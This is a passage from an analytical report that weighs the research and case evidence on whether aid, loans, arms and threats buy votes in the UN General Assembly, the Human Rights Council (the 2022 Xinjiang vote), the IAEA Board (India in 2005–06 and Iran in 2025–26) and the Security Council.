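*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*

to the government, where *R* is the value of siding with Washington and getting a reward, and *N* the value of siding with it and getting nothing. Voting against is worth *pP*, where *P* is the value of opposing Washington and losing aid. The model sets the value of opposing it without punishment at zero. The more *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N* exceeds *pP*, the likelier the government is to vote with the United States.

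Carter and Stone estimated *r* and *p* from what happened to American aid after 14,337 votes by 136 countries, then looked for the values of *R*, *N* and *P* that best explained the votes. They counted abstentions as support. Aid counted as a reward or punishment only if it was well above or below the amount forecast from existing American commitments and the country's past aid. By this measure, punishment followed 4.6 percent of votes against the United States, and a reward followed 7 percent of votes with it.

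The table gives their estimates for governments that score −9, −1 and 7 on a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic) and are otherwise typical.

| | Autocracy | Mixed regime | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the US votes no** | | | |
| Chance of punishment for opposing it | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Chance of reward for supporting it | 3.2% | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| Chance of voting with it | 7.1% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
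| **When the US votes yes** | | | |
| Chance of punishment for opposing it | 6.1% | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Chance of reward for supporting it | 2.5% | 5.4% | 11.1% |
| Chance of voting with it | 88.2% | 96.3% | 99.4% |

The United States rewards and punishes democracies more than other regimes for their votes. Carter and Stone suggest that it can't easily cut aid to autocracies, which it gives for the sake of military bases or regional stability, and that Congress dislikes giving dictators more. Punishment is most likely when the United States votes yes, and democracies then almost always vote with it. When it votes no, punishment is rarer and democracies support it less often than mixed regimes do. Carter and Stone conclude that democracies in the developing world are more opposed to American positions than autocracies are, but vote with the United States because they believe its threats and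 promises.

The votes of right-wing governments fit this account. When the United States votes no, they vote with it 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for left-wing governments. Right-wing governments should be at least as sympathetic to the United States, but it is less likely to reward or punish them. Carter and Stone also tried a simpler model in which governments ignore the chance of reward or punishment, and it explained democracies' votes significantly worse.

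Their evidence that democracies' underlying preferences are more opposed is weaker, because one of the two estimates behind it isn't statistically significant. Their main example, Pakistan, also has a problem. It had six punishments and three rewards in its eleven years of democracy from 1988 to 1998, and only one of either in seven years of autocracy. But the United States suspended most aid to Pakistan in 1990 over its nuclear programme, so Pakistan would have lost money however it voted.

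Chiou and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that almost none of the main results held up. In their estimates, autocracies were more sensitive to American rewards and punishments than democracies. They objected that Carter and Stone's model leaves out money paid in advance to win over opponents, which could create hidden links between a government's vote and Washington's response. But when they allowed for such links, their estimates of them were close to zero, with very wide margins of error.

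Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the two teams counted votes. Aid changes once a year, while a country casts ten or more important votes in that time, so the 14,337 votes contain far less information than the same number of independent observations would. Chiou and colleagues therefore drew one vote from each year. Carter and Stone had run a similar check, using one random vote per country per year, and reported that their key results held. The reanalysis is a preliminary draft marked incomplete, and its estimates are imprecise. It gives good reason to doubt the finding about democracies but isn't strong enough to establish the opposite.

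### The votes Washington counts

The State Department marked only 14 of 99 Assembly votes as important in its 2016 report, according to the Center for Global Development. A government that sells its vote to the United States should shift towards the American position on those votes but not on the rest. According to Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, Dreher and Jensen (2013) found something close to this. After a change of leader, countries often moved towards the United States on important votes and much less on others. A new leader who simply liked America better should have moved towards it on both kinds of vote. But American diplomats also lobby hardest on the important votes, so persuasion could produce the same pattern without any money.

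Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, studied 93 developing countries between 2000 and 2016. Governments that voted with the United States more often in general received more aid afterwards, but siding with it on important votes brought little extra. Kamanga concludes that governments use their votes to show donors that they are good partners. This conflicts with Carter and Stone less than it seems to, because Kamanga measured aid from all the main Western donors and their allies together, and a donor such as Denmark has no reason to pay for a vote just because the State Department listed it as important. Countries that sent larger delegations to the Assembly also received slightly more aid, which suggests that some of the money goes to governments that attend and ask for it.

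A state can also change its vote without being paid to. Brazys and Panke (2017), in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, found that aid-dependent states vote less consistently, but so do states with small budgets and few diplomats, which often need time to develop a position on a resolution. Many states are both short of staff and dependent on aid. Some also miss votes deliberately. Heraty and Kilby cite Morse and Coggins (2024), who found that states were more likely to miss a vote while attending others the same day when the great powers disagreed. Carter and Stone excluded absences, so their estimates would miss a government that was paid to be absent.

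### When aid changes for other reasons

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that US budget support and untied grants did the most to bring votes into line with the United States. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. Recipient governments can spend budget support and untied grants fairly freely, which makes this aid a convenient way to pay for a vote.

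Pinotti and Settimo, in a Bank of Italy paper, came closer to the budget-crisis test. They studied lending to 143 developing countries from 1980 to 2004 by the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Countries that borrowed more voted with the United States more often at the UN. But commodity prices and natural disasters also change how much aid countries receive, for reasons unrelated to UN votes. When Pinotti and Settimo used only those changes, the effect of aid on voting was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

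This result is good evidence that aid does not by itself make governments friendlier to the US. It is much weaker evidence against vote buying, where the money is conditional on the vote. A country that gets a loan because of a hurricane would probably have got it however it voted. The result also covers only money from a multilateral lender, so it can't show whether direct US aid buys votes.

In *Shifting political influence?*, Steinwand (2024) uses debt crises instead and argues that they bring a debtor's votes closer to the West's. A government in a debt crisis needs its creditors' help, so its situation is closer to a real bargain than that of a government hit by a hurricane. But a debt crisis can also bring down the government, and a new one may vote differently because it has different views.

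### What each design can establish

Evidence that money follows seats, such as Kuziemko and Werker's, establishes the least, because it leaves out how members voted.

Evidence that money follows votes is more informative, because it shows what the donor is rewarding. Dippel's evidence is the strongest, since having rival donors rules out most other explanations and Japan's money clearly came after countries changed sides. Dreher, Lang and colleagues studied Council decisions that matter far more than whaling, but had no opposing donor to compare with the United States. Kamanga's results are harder to interpret because they combine donors with different aims. Even Dippel's study can't establish how many of Japan's supporters would have voted with it without the money.

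It is hardest to show that money changes votes. Carter and Stone try, but their answer depends on a disputed model. Pinotti and Settimo rely less on a model of bargaining, but they study changes in aid that nobody offered in return for a vote. A better test would use a sudden change in the payments governments could hope for. The United States may have created one when it cancelled more than 80 percent of USAID's programmes (Kamanga's figure). If the aid was buying votes, the governments that lost the most should now vote with the United States less often on the resolutions it marks as important. American positions at the UN can change too, so the comparison would have to be limited to resolutions that return every year and on which the United States still votes as it did before.

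## Chinese development finance and votes with China

China doesn't publish figures on its development finance, so researchers piece them together project by project. Their totals combine grants, concessional loans and loans on terms close to commercial ones. Most of the money is in the last group, which comes from state-owned banks. A grant is a gift, and so is part of the value of a concessional loan, because its interest rate is below the market rate. A near-commercial loan can still be a side payment if no other lender would have made it, but the borrower has to repay it, so the amount lent greatly overstates the gain.

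The meaning of a correlation between Chinese money and votes also depends on the kind of money. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) blame much of the controversy over Chinese "aid" on a failure to separate concessional money from the rest. They found that in Africa, foreign policy mainly explains who gets concessional money, while economic interests better explain who gets commercial loans. If countries that receive more concessional aid vote with China more often, China may be rewarding countries that were already friendly. That explanation is less likely for commercial loans, because the banks choose borrowers largely for profit.

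*Hidden Strings Attached* (Raess, Ren and Wagner, 2022) found that democracies that received more commercial finance from China voted more like China in the UN General Assembly, but autocracies that received more did not. Carter and Stone found a similar contrast for American aid and attributed it to more credible threats. A simpler possible explanation for China's case is that many autocracies already vote with Beijing and have little room to move closer. The "strings" in the title are also inferred from the votes, and a government that wants more loans may try to please the lender without being asked.

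Governments that receive Chinese money might vote with China because of the money, or because they share its view that outsiders shouldn't judge a state's internal affairs. Their recognition of Beijing instead of Taiwan might also explain both the money and the votes.

### Recognition, similar governments and trade

Recognition is the one political condition that China openly attaches to its aid. Steinwand cites work by Hoeffler and Sterck (2022) showing that Chinese finance to African countries rose after they switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing. This is good evidence that China pays for recognition, but recognising Beijing isn't the same as voting with it in an international body. Recognition can also make the effect of money on votes look larger than it is. Countries that recognise Taipei get little money from China and have few reasons to vote with it, so comparing them with countries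 that recognise Beijing would show money and votes rising together even if China had never bought a vote.

Diplomatic recognition doesn't explain much of the voting, however. In *What Friends Are Made Of*, Strüver (2012) used General Assembly votes from 1990 to 2008 to study what distinguished the countries that voted most like China. Diplomatic ties with Beijing predicted alignment over the whole period, but the link was weaker and no longer significant after 1999.

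Similarity to China's political system was the most consistent predictor of close alignment. Each additional point on Strüver's similarity scale raised the odds by about 50 percent. Countries that had recently received major Chinese weapons had more than twice the odds of close alignment, and countries with more Chinese aid projects also had higher odds. When Strüver put all the explanations into one model, political similarity still had a strong effect, but the effect of aid was no longer statistically significant.

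Strüver then separated countries that were already closely aligned with China from those that were not. For countries not yet closely aligned, each additional aid project was associated with roughly double the odds of becoming so. Aid made no detectable difference among countries that were already closely aligned, but those that depended more on trade with China were more likely to stay aligned. This pattern is consistent with China using aid to buy votes it didn't already have, but it could also arise if governments were already warming to Beijing, and Strüver doesn't claim to have shown that the aid caused the votes. The data end before 2013, when China launched the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

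Studies disagree on whether trade with China moves countries closer to its foreign policy positions. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps studied China's trade with Africa and Latin America from 1992 to 2006 and found that developing countries that traded more with China moved closer to its positions. The Journalist's Resource notes that this contradicts earlier work by Robert Ross and Scott Kastner, who found no such link. *Power Plays and Balancing Acts* reports that trade with China moved African states towards American positions, except in votes on human rights.

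Even if Flores-Macías and Kreps are right, trade is a doubtful case of vote buying. They wrote in The Diplomat (2013) that China may have no deliberate plan to align its trading partners with itself. If China were using access to its market to win votes, the countries that export the most to it should be the most aligned. Strüver found a clear link between alignment and imports from China, but none with exports to China except among its closest followers.

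### Old debts and new money

Steinwand's study of debt crises covers 26 low-income countries from 1990 to 2020 and places each on a scale according to its General Assembly votes, with the United States near one end and China near the other. When countries that owed more to China than to Western lenders fell behind on their debts, their votes moved towards the West. This gives a reason to doubt the common account that countries vote with China because they owe it money.

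Steinwand's explanation is that China rarely writes off debt, and its rescue loans are expensive. A government that can't pay therefore turns to the IMF and Western creditors, who are reluctant to provide it if the money will go to repaying China. Siding with the West at the UN is one way to win them over. In the typical case, a country that owed China about 73 percent of its debt to the two sides and fell another $69 million behind moved about 7 percent of the way from China's position to the American one. (The 73 percent is a conversion from Steinwand's index of how far a country's debt tilts towards China.)

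China rescues some debtors, and they vote differently. Lang and Steinert (2025), in *The Illiberal Challenge to the Liberal International Order*, collected votes from 2006 to 2023 in the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. The council is a good place to look for Chinese influence because China and the United States cast the same vote there on only 2 of 189 resolutions.

Lang and Steinert measured the gap between how often members supported resolutions that China backed and how often they supported resolutions that it didn't. The gap was 42 percentage points wider for countries that received a Chinese bailout that year than for those that didn't. In their strictest test, which compares votes on the same resolution, it was 14 points wider. The gap was also wider for countries that received more Chinese aid. But joining the Belt and Road Initiative, receiving a visit from a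 Chinese leader or hosting a Confucius Institute, which promotes Chinese language and culture, made no detectable difference.

These estimates account for each country's own human rights record and for how far the resolution protects human rights. This largely addresses the concern that China funds repressive governments that would have voted with it anyway. The estimates don't account for a government growing closer to China in the same year that it runs out of money, and Lang and Steinert caution against interpreting their results as causal.

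Steinwand's results and Lang and Steinert's are compatible if governments care more about future loans than past ones. Debtors would then move towards the West when they hope for its help, and towards China when it rescues them. The size of a country's debt to China would be a poor measure of China's influence over its vote. American aid cuts should also push recipients towards China, even if China offers nothing new. Neither study tests this on the 2025 cuts, since Steinwand's data end in 2020 and Lang and Steinert's in 2023.

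There is also good evidence that how governments rule at home affects how they vote on human rights. Lang and Steinert found that countries that respect their citizens' physical safety tend to support resolutions that protect human rights, while countries that don't tend to support resolutions that do the opposite. In *The Backsliding Bloc*, Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) found that democracies that have become less liberal sided with autocracies against the established Western democracies on the most sensitive and intrusive issues in the Human Rights Council. Governments that expect to be criticised next have a reason to vote against scrutiny even if nobody pays them to.

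All of this research covers recorded votes, which are a minority of the Human Rights Council's decisions. Ultes (2026), in *Kongruenzen im Abstimmungsverhalten mit Deutschland und China im UN-Menschenrechtsrat 2025*, counted 92 resolutions adopted in 2025, only 25 of them after a vote. Payments might also go to whoever decides what is discussed. *Strategies of a rising power* argues that China is especially likely to direct money to countries that chair regional organisations, because the chair helps set the agenda.

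### The vote on Xinjiang

On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. It concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups, including arbitrary detention, may amount to crimes against humanity. Twenty-six mostly Western countries asked the Human Rights Council to debate the assessment. On 6 October the Council refused, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions.

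*The West versus Beijing* (Hendrix and Noland 2023) includes a roll call that matches that tally. The abstainers were Argentina, Armenia, Benin, Brazil, Gambia, India, Libya, Malawi, Malaysia, Mexico and Ukraine. Somalia was the only Muslim-majority country that voted yes, while Pakistan, Indonesia and Qatar were among those that voted no.

The motion did not require governments to decide whether the assessment was right, so they could vote no without disputing any of its facts. Such a vote is easier to give, and probably cheaper to buy, than a vote that the abuses never happened. The result was much the same, since the Human Rights Council took no further action on the assessment.

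Unlike most Security Council votes, this vote was close enough that a few payments could have decided it. As on the IAEA Board, a simple majority is enough and abstentions don't count. The motion would have passed by 17 to 16 if three countries that voted no had abstained, by 19 to 17 if two of them had voted yes, or by 20 to 19 if three countries that abstained had voted yes.

Many observers attributed the votes to Chinese money. Anna Hayes, writing in East Asia Forum, accused Beijing of using the Belt and Road Initiative for coercion and inducement, and Bloomberg described China as rallying developing nations in need of financial support. Hendrix and Noland tested this explanation against 13 others. They ran 16,384 regressions, one for each combination of the 14 explanations, and calculated how likely each explanation was to help predict the votes. The table shows some of the results.

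| Explanation | Probability that it helps predict the votes |
|---|---|
| Chinese arms received, 2012–2022 | 99% |
| Level of liberal democracy | 91% |
| NATO membership | 56% |
| Share of exports going to China | 37% |
| Belt and Road membership | 29% |
| Respect for citizens' physical safety | 9% |
| Muslim majority, or membership of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 9% |
| Separatist conflict or discrimination against minorities | 8% |
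| Debt to China | 8% |

Debt to China predicted votes no better than explanations that hardly anyone had proposed. Hendrix and Noland's debt figures are from 2017, five years before the vote, and measure what countries owed rather than what anyone offered them. Still, their result, like Steinwand's, gives little support to the idea that debtors simply vote with their creditor. American arms and dependence on the American market didn't predict votes either.

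The low figure for separatist conflict and discrimination weakens one version of the shared-views explanation, that governments voted no to avoid drawing attention to their own minorities. The high figure for democracy supports a broader version. *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad* (Wang, Pearson and Kastner, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about countries' positions on Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Countries with closer economic ties to China were less likely to criticise it, but democracy and economic development mattered more.

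Recognition of Taipei probably mattered too, at least in a few cases. Honduras, the Marshall Islands and Paraguay all recognised Taipei at the time and voted yes. Honduras and Paraguay cast the only yes votes from Latin America. They had less Chinese money to lose than their neighbours and less reason to spare Beijing embarrassment, so their votes don't show which of these factors mattered.

The link with weapons is much clearer. This table covers every member except China.

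| | Yes | Abstained | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received Chinese arms, 2012–2022 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Received none | 17 | 8 | 5 |

Hendrix and Noland conclude that arms exports helped shield China from scrutiny, but they know of no public evidence of an explicit deal. China might have threatened to stop supplying weapons or spare parts. The arms could equally reflect existing friendly relations, since governments tend to buy weapons from countries they trust, and China's customers are less democratic on average. Whether a country had received any Chinese arms predicted its vote slightly better than how much it had received, and Strüver found much the same in the General Assembly. This fits friendly relations better than vote buying, in which larger transfers should win more support.

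The evidence of inducement in the Xinjiang vote is circumstantial and concerns arms more than debts. There is a more specific allegation about Cameroon, which voted no, but it concerns debt relief and a 2019 election at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Hendrix and Noland's results count against the claim that China won its majority by buying many votes with loans. They can't rule out that it bought three votes, which would have been enough, because three votes among 46 would barely change the averages. Finding those votes would take an insider's account like Atherton Martin's of Dominica.

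## Payments and pressure around the IAEA Board's findings

The IAEA's Board of Governors votes on findings themselves, such as whether Iran has broken its nuclear obligations, whereas the Xinjiang motion was only about whether to hold a debate. American and Indian officials made statements about what India stood to gain or lose in two such Board votes, in 2005 and 2006.

### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

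States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes the report to the Board. The Board then makes a formal finding, calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance, and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can take these steps together or one after another, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. Findings are rare. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases up to 2022.

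Voting begins only when a matter reaches the Board. The Director General attends its meetings but cannot vote. Under the IAEA's Statute, staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Governors, however, each represent a government and vote as it instructs. A state that wants to stop a finding can therefore make offers to other governments without breaking its promise about the staff.

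In the Iranian case of 2025, the IAEA's staff supplied the facts and its Board drew the legal conclusion. The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, and that the agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept out of inspectors' sight. The Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance, but put off the report to the Security Council.

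An opponent of a finding can try to buy absences or votes to adjourn, as well as votes against the finding. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, any governor can move to adjourn the debate, and the Board votes on that motion at once. A vote to adjourn, like a vote against debating Xinjiang, doesn't commit a government to a position on the evidence. The Board also needs two thirds of its governors for a quorum, so twelve absences would stop it from acting. Undoing a resolution is harder than stopping one, because for four months after adopting it the Board can reconsider it only by a two-thirds majority.

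### Technical aid for Board members

The IAEA also hands out aid, which may give its larger donors a way to reward Board members. Its technical cooperation programme pays for training, equipment and expert advice in fields such as radiotherapy, pest control and groundwater. Member states fund the programme through voluntary contributions, and the Board approves its projects. The United States gave about a quarter of the contributions between 2004 and 2012. The Statute bars the agency from giving aid on political conditions that conflict with the Statute's rules.

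Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* (2017) examined who received this aid between 2004 and 2012, using 1,313 country-years from 157 member states. It measured each country's political distance from the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly. Among the countries furthest from the United States, those that had sat on the Board the year before were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive aid than those that had not. The link remained when Getmansky dropped the half of the sample closest to the United States.

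For the countries closest to the United States, a Board seat was associated with a drop of about 70 percentage points in the chance of receiving aid. Getmansky suggests this is probably because many of these countries are rich and advanced in nuclear technology. Such countries often sit on the Board and seldom ask for help.

Among countries that received aid, a Board seat made no significant difference overall to how much they got. Only designated members, the nuclear-advanced states that the outgoing Board chooses, received more, and only if they were far from Washington. A designated member like South Africa got 77 percent more than a similar country without a designated seat (95 percent confidence interval 21 to 159 percent). For a country like Argentina, which is somewhat closer to the United States, the effect was not significant. The estimate must rest on a handful of countries, because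 there are only about a dozen designated seats and rich countries hold most of them.

The sums are so small that they would hardly change a foreign ministry's position on Iran, although the pattern looks like the dirty-work hypothesis, in which Washington pays unfriendly governments through international lenders. The average country received $403,457 a year from the programme, so a 77 percent increase would be worth about $310,000, which might matter to a nuclear research institute. By comparison, Kuziemko and Werker estimated that a Security Council seat was worth $16 million a year in US aid alone.

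Board members might also get the extra aid without anyone seeking their votes. The IAEA publishes the names of recipients but not of countries that asked and were refused, so researchers can't tell whether a country that received nothing was refused or never applied. A government on the Board has diplomats following the agency's business and might apply more often. It also helps approve the projects, including its own. Getmansky points out that there is no sign of countries far from Washington holding back from applying. Even if they don't, a Board seat could lead them to apply more than they otherwise would.

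Getmansky uses the example of Syria, which sat on the Board in 2005 and 2006 and received about $500,000 a year in aid before and during its term. In later years it received $1,296,000 and $838,000 from projects approved while it was a member. Yet in February 2006 Syria was one of three members that voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council. If Washington was trying to buy Syria's cooperation, it failed on that vote. The study found that aid rose with Board membership, but it didn't analyse votes, so it can't show that aid changed how anyone voted.

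Getmansky has better evidence that aid rewards a different concession, accepting the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. After accepting it, countries far from Washington also became more likely to receive aid and received more of it. The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year before 2009, when it signed the protocol and received $455,700. Such aid would be payment for a policy rather than a vote, and the policy strengthens the inspections on which findings depend.

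### India's votes of 2005 and 2006

India had far more at stake than a technical aid project. Because it has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had been cut off from most of the world's trade in reactors and fuel. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal to open that trade. The deal still needed the approval of the US Congress and an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Some members of Congress linked the deal to Iran. According to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus that was hostile to India's policy, Tom Lantos told a House committee that India had to choose between the "ayatollahs" of terror and the United States.

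On 24 September 2005 India voted for the resolution that found Iran in non-compliance, while Russia, China and several developing countries abstained. India's ambassador then told the Board that the finding "is not justified" and that calling the situation a threat to international peace would be inaccurate (quoted in Varadarajan 2007, *More on Rademaker, India and Iran*). India thus disputed the central finding of a resolution it had supported, which goes beyond the common practice of voting for a text while disliking parts of it.

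India defended its vote by saying that the resolution gained time, because the Board did not yet report Iran to the Security Council. The head of India's foreign service, Shyam Saran, reportedly told Iran's ambassador that India had tried to act in Iran's interests. If India had promised its support in return for a softer text, that would have been ordinary bargaining over the resolution. Otherwise the defence is weak, because the resolution passed by 22 votes to 1 and would have granted the same delay if India had abstained.

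Iran responded to India's vote against it by calling off an agreement to sell India 5 million tons of liquefied natural gas a year for 25 years, starting in 2009. The journalist Amit Baruah, writing in Dawn, put the agreement's value at $21 billion. India's loss was much smaller, since it would have had to pay for the gas, but finding another supplier could have been expensive. Iran's foreign ministry also said that countries that had voted against Iran would suffer economically. The cancellation could influence only later votes, and India voted against Iran again at the next opportunity.

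According to a leaked US diplomatic cable of 3 October 2005, Hamid Ali Rao of the Indian foreign ministry told the American diplomat Geoff Pyatt, "We have to be reassured about what we'll get for these decisions." Pyatt thanked India for its vote and said that it would help the nuclear deal in Congress and advance India's own security. Baruah concludes that Washington had probably given assurances before the vote. Alternatively, Rao could have been trying to collect a reward for a decision India had made for several reasons, and "these decisions" may have covered more than Iran. The remark is still good evidence that Indian officials saw a connection between the vote and the deal, because Rao made it in private within ten days of the vote.

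The connection became public in January 2006, before the second vote, when the US ambassador, David Mulford, told the Press Trust of India that the effect on Congress would be "devastating" if India did not vote against Iran. Dawn's *India pressed to vote against Iran* (2006) reports that he predicted the deal would then die in Congress, though not because the Bush administration wanted it to. Mulford also argued on the merits that if India opposed an Iranian bomb, it should put that on record.

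India's government rejected any link between the vote and the deal. The next day Saran called Mulford in to complain, and Mulford expressed regret and said his remarks had been taken out of context, according to *Alleged Remarks by US Ambassador* (2006), a reply to parliament by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Both governments had a reason to deny a bargain, since an Indian government that admitted selling its vote would have been in trouble at home.

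Mulford presented the warning as a forecast about Congress. The administration did not control the votes there, so it could not have guaranteed the deal anyway. But a forecast can put as much pressure on a country as a threat. If India believed this one, it knew it might lose the deal by voting no or abstaining.

On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. India voted yes. The Indian government told parliament that its policy was to resolve the dispute through dialogue within the IAEA (Ministry of External Affairs, *India's Stand on Nuclear Issue of Iran*, 2006). That policy does not easily explain a vote to send the dispute to the Security Council.

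A year later Stephen Rademaker, the former assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation policy towards Iran, spoke at a defence institute in New Delhi. According to Varadarajan, who was in the audience, Rademaker called India's two votes the best illustration of its new attitude to non-proliferation, then added, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced." He said congressional hearings on the nuclear deal had played a decisive part. Mulford, still the ambassador, disowned the remark, and Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador to India, called it a misquotation.

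Varadarajan was a journalist who opposed India's votes, and he was the only witness to give an account under his own name. But Rademaker had not disputed the quotation by March 2007, when Varadarajan spoke about it. Rademaker had also just joined a lobbying firm that worked for the Indian government, so he had little reason to invent the story. However, he was not among the officials closest to the nuclear negotiations and could not have known for certain what Singh would have done without the deal. "Coerced" is also the wrong word in Eldar's terms. The United States was free not to go ahead with the deal, so a threat to drop it would amount to offering the deal in exchange for India's vote.

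India also had its own reasons to vote against Iran. It did not want another nuclear-armed state in its region, and it was trying to convince the world that it could be trusted with nuclear technology. Those reasons explain the February vote fairly well, because Russia and China also voted yes then and India's vote no longer stood out. They explain the September vote less well, because India told the Board that the finding was unjustified, which a government convinced by the evidence would not normally do. Without the nuclear deal, India would most likely have abstained in September. The evidence of pressure is stronger for February, but it is less clear that India would have voted differently without it.

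Both resolutions would have passed without India's support, by 21 to 1 and 26 to 3 had it abstained. Washington gained broader backing. Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, welcomed the September vote as a blow to Iran's effort to turn the dispute into one between rich and developing countries. India waited years for its reward. By 2013 the deal had brought it nuclear fuel but no new power plants, Baruah wrote. The delay helped Washington in one respect, because India was still waiting for the deal when the second vote came.

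### From 19 votes to 23

The Board adopted many more resolutions on Iran in the years that followed, including five between 2020 and 2024, but it did not make another finding of non-compliance until June 2025. The table lists the two votes of 2005 and 2006 and the four most recent.

| Date | Yes | No | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
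| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information on its uranium |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Demanded information and access |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The Board made its latest finding of Iranian non-compliance in June 2025, though some accounts differ. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026, and IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both years. But the Board "finds" non-compliance only in the June 2025 resolution. In the June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance over the past twelve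 months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the resolutions, also gave the date as June 2025 when they addressed the Board in September 2026.

Any estimate of what it would have cost to stop the IAEA Board's non-compliance finding against Iran should use the June 2025 vote, which AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported as 19 in favour and 3 against. Turning eight of those yes votes into noes would have defeated the finding, whereas defeating the report to the Security Council in September 2026 would have taken ten. The Board made the finding a day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, so it can't have been responding to Iran shutting inspectors out afterwards.

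Fifteen months passed between the finding and the report, although the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors say the Board put off the report at successive meetings to give Iran time to cooperate. Such a delay needs no majority and lasts as long as the states that could force a vote choose not to. A government that wanted to protect Iran could have offered a sponsor something to wait, and no vote tally would have recorded it. Nothing suggests that anyone did, and the sponsors had other reasons to wait, including talks between Washington and Tehran.

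Support grew from 19 votes to 23 between November 2025 and September 2026. The same 35 states held seats for all three votes, because the Board changes its membership only at the end of the General Conference, which meets after the Board's September session. At least four governments that had not voted yes in November therefore did so by September. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) and *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) report that Russia, China and Niger voted no each time.

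A search for bought votes would naturally start with those governments, but press reports of the Board's closed meetings do not list which states voted yes or abstained. The sponsors thanked thirteen co-sponsors by name. If all thirteen sit on the Board, they and the four sponsors account for 17 of the 23 yes votes, leaving six from governments that did not sponsor the text.

Governments had reasons other than payment to change their votes. By September 2026, according to the sponsors, Iran was blocking all inspections on the ground, and its bombed enrichment plants had not been inspected for more than a year. The resolution also asked for less than the earlier ones did. It forwarded a finding the Board had already made, and the sponsors presented doing so as a legal duty. Iran replied that American and Israeli attacks had made access impossible. Its foreign ministry said that about a third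 of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, which is correct if the member that did not vote is counted.

Lobbying is well documented. Iran International reported that in November 2024 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, telephoned the foreign ministers of Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa and asked them to block a resolution. Burkina Faso voted against the finding in June 2025, but nobody has reported that Iran offered it anything. Two days before the September 2026 vote, Iran warned that it would retaliate if the resolution passed. The European Union openly asked every Board member to vote yes, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

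No Reuters, AFP, Associated Press or Arms Control Today report on the four recent votes mentions a payment to a Board member or a threat to take away a particular benefit. Three months after the latest vote, the lack of such reports is weak evidence that no payments or threats were made. In India's case, Mulford gave his warning four months after the first vote, Rademaker made his remark seventeen months after it, and the cable took years to leak.

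Few of the votes in 2026 were worth buying, which is a better reason to doubt that anyone paid much for them. The sponsors already had a comfortable majority. Iran had little to gain from stopping the report, because UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 and Iran's allies Russia and China could veto new ones. The votes of June 2025 would have been worth more to Iran, because the finding was still open and the Board had not found Iran in non-compliance for almost twenty years.

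## The failed search for nine votes on Iraq in 2003

Unlike the sponsors of the recent resolutions on Iran, the United States and Britain had no votes to spare in early 2003. They needed the votes of nearly every undecided member of the UN Security Council and failed to get them.

On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution on Iraq's alleged chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council had adopted unanimously the previous November, had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The new draft asked the Council only to decide that Iraq had failed to take that opportunity, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war. That finding would have been contested, and France, Germany and Russia thought it would authorise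 an invasion. A revised draft of 7 March gave Iraq until 17 March to show full cooperation. The sponsors withdrew it on 17 March without a vote, so nobody can be sure how the undecided members would have voted.

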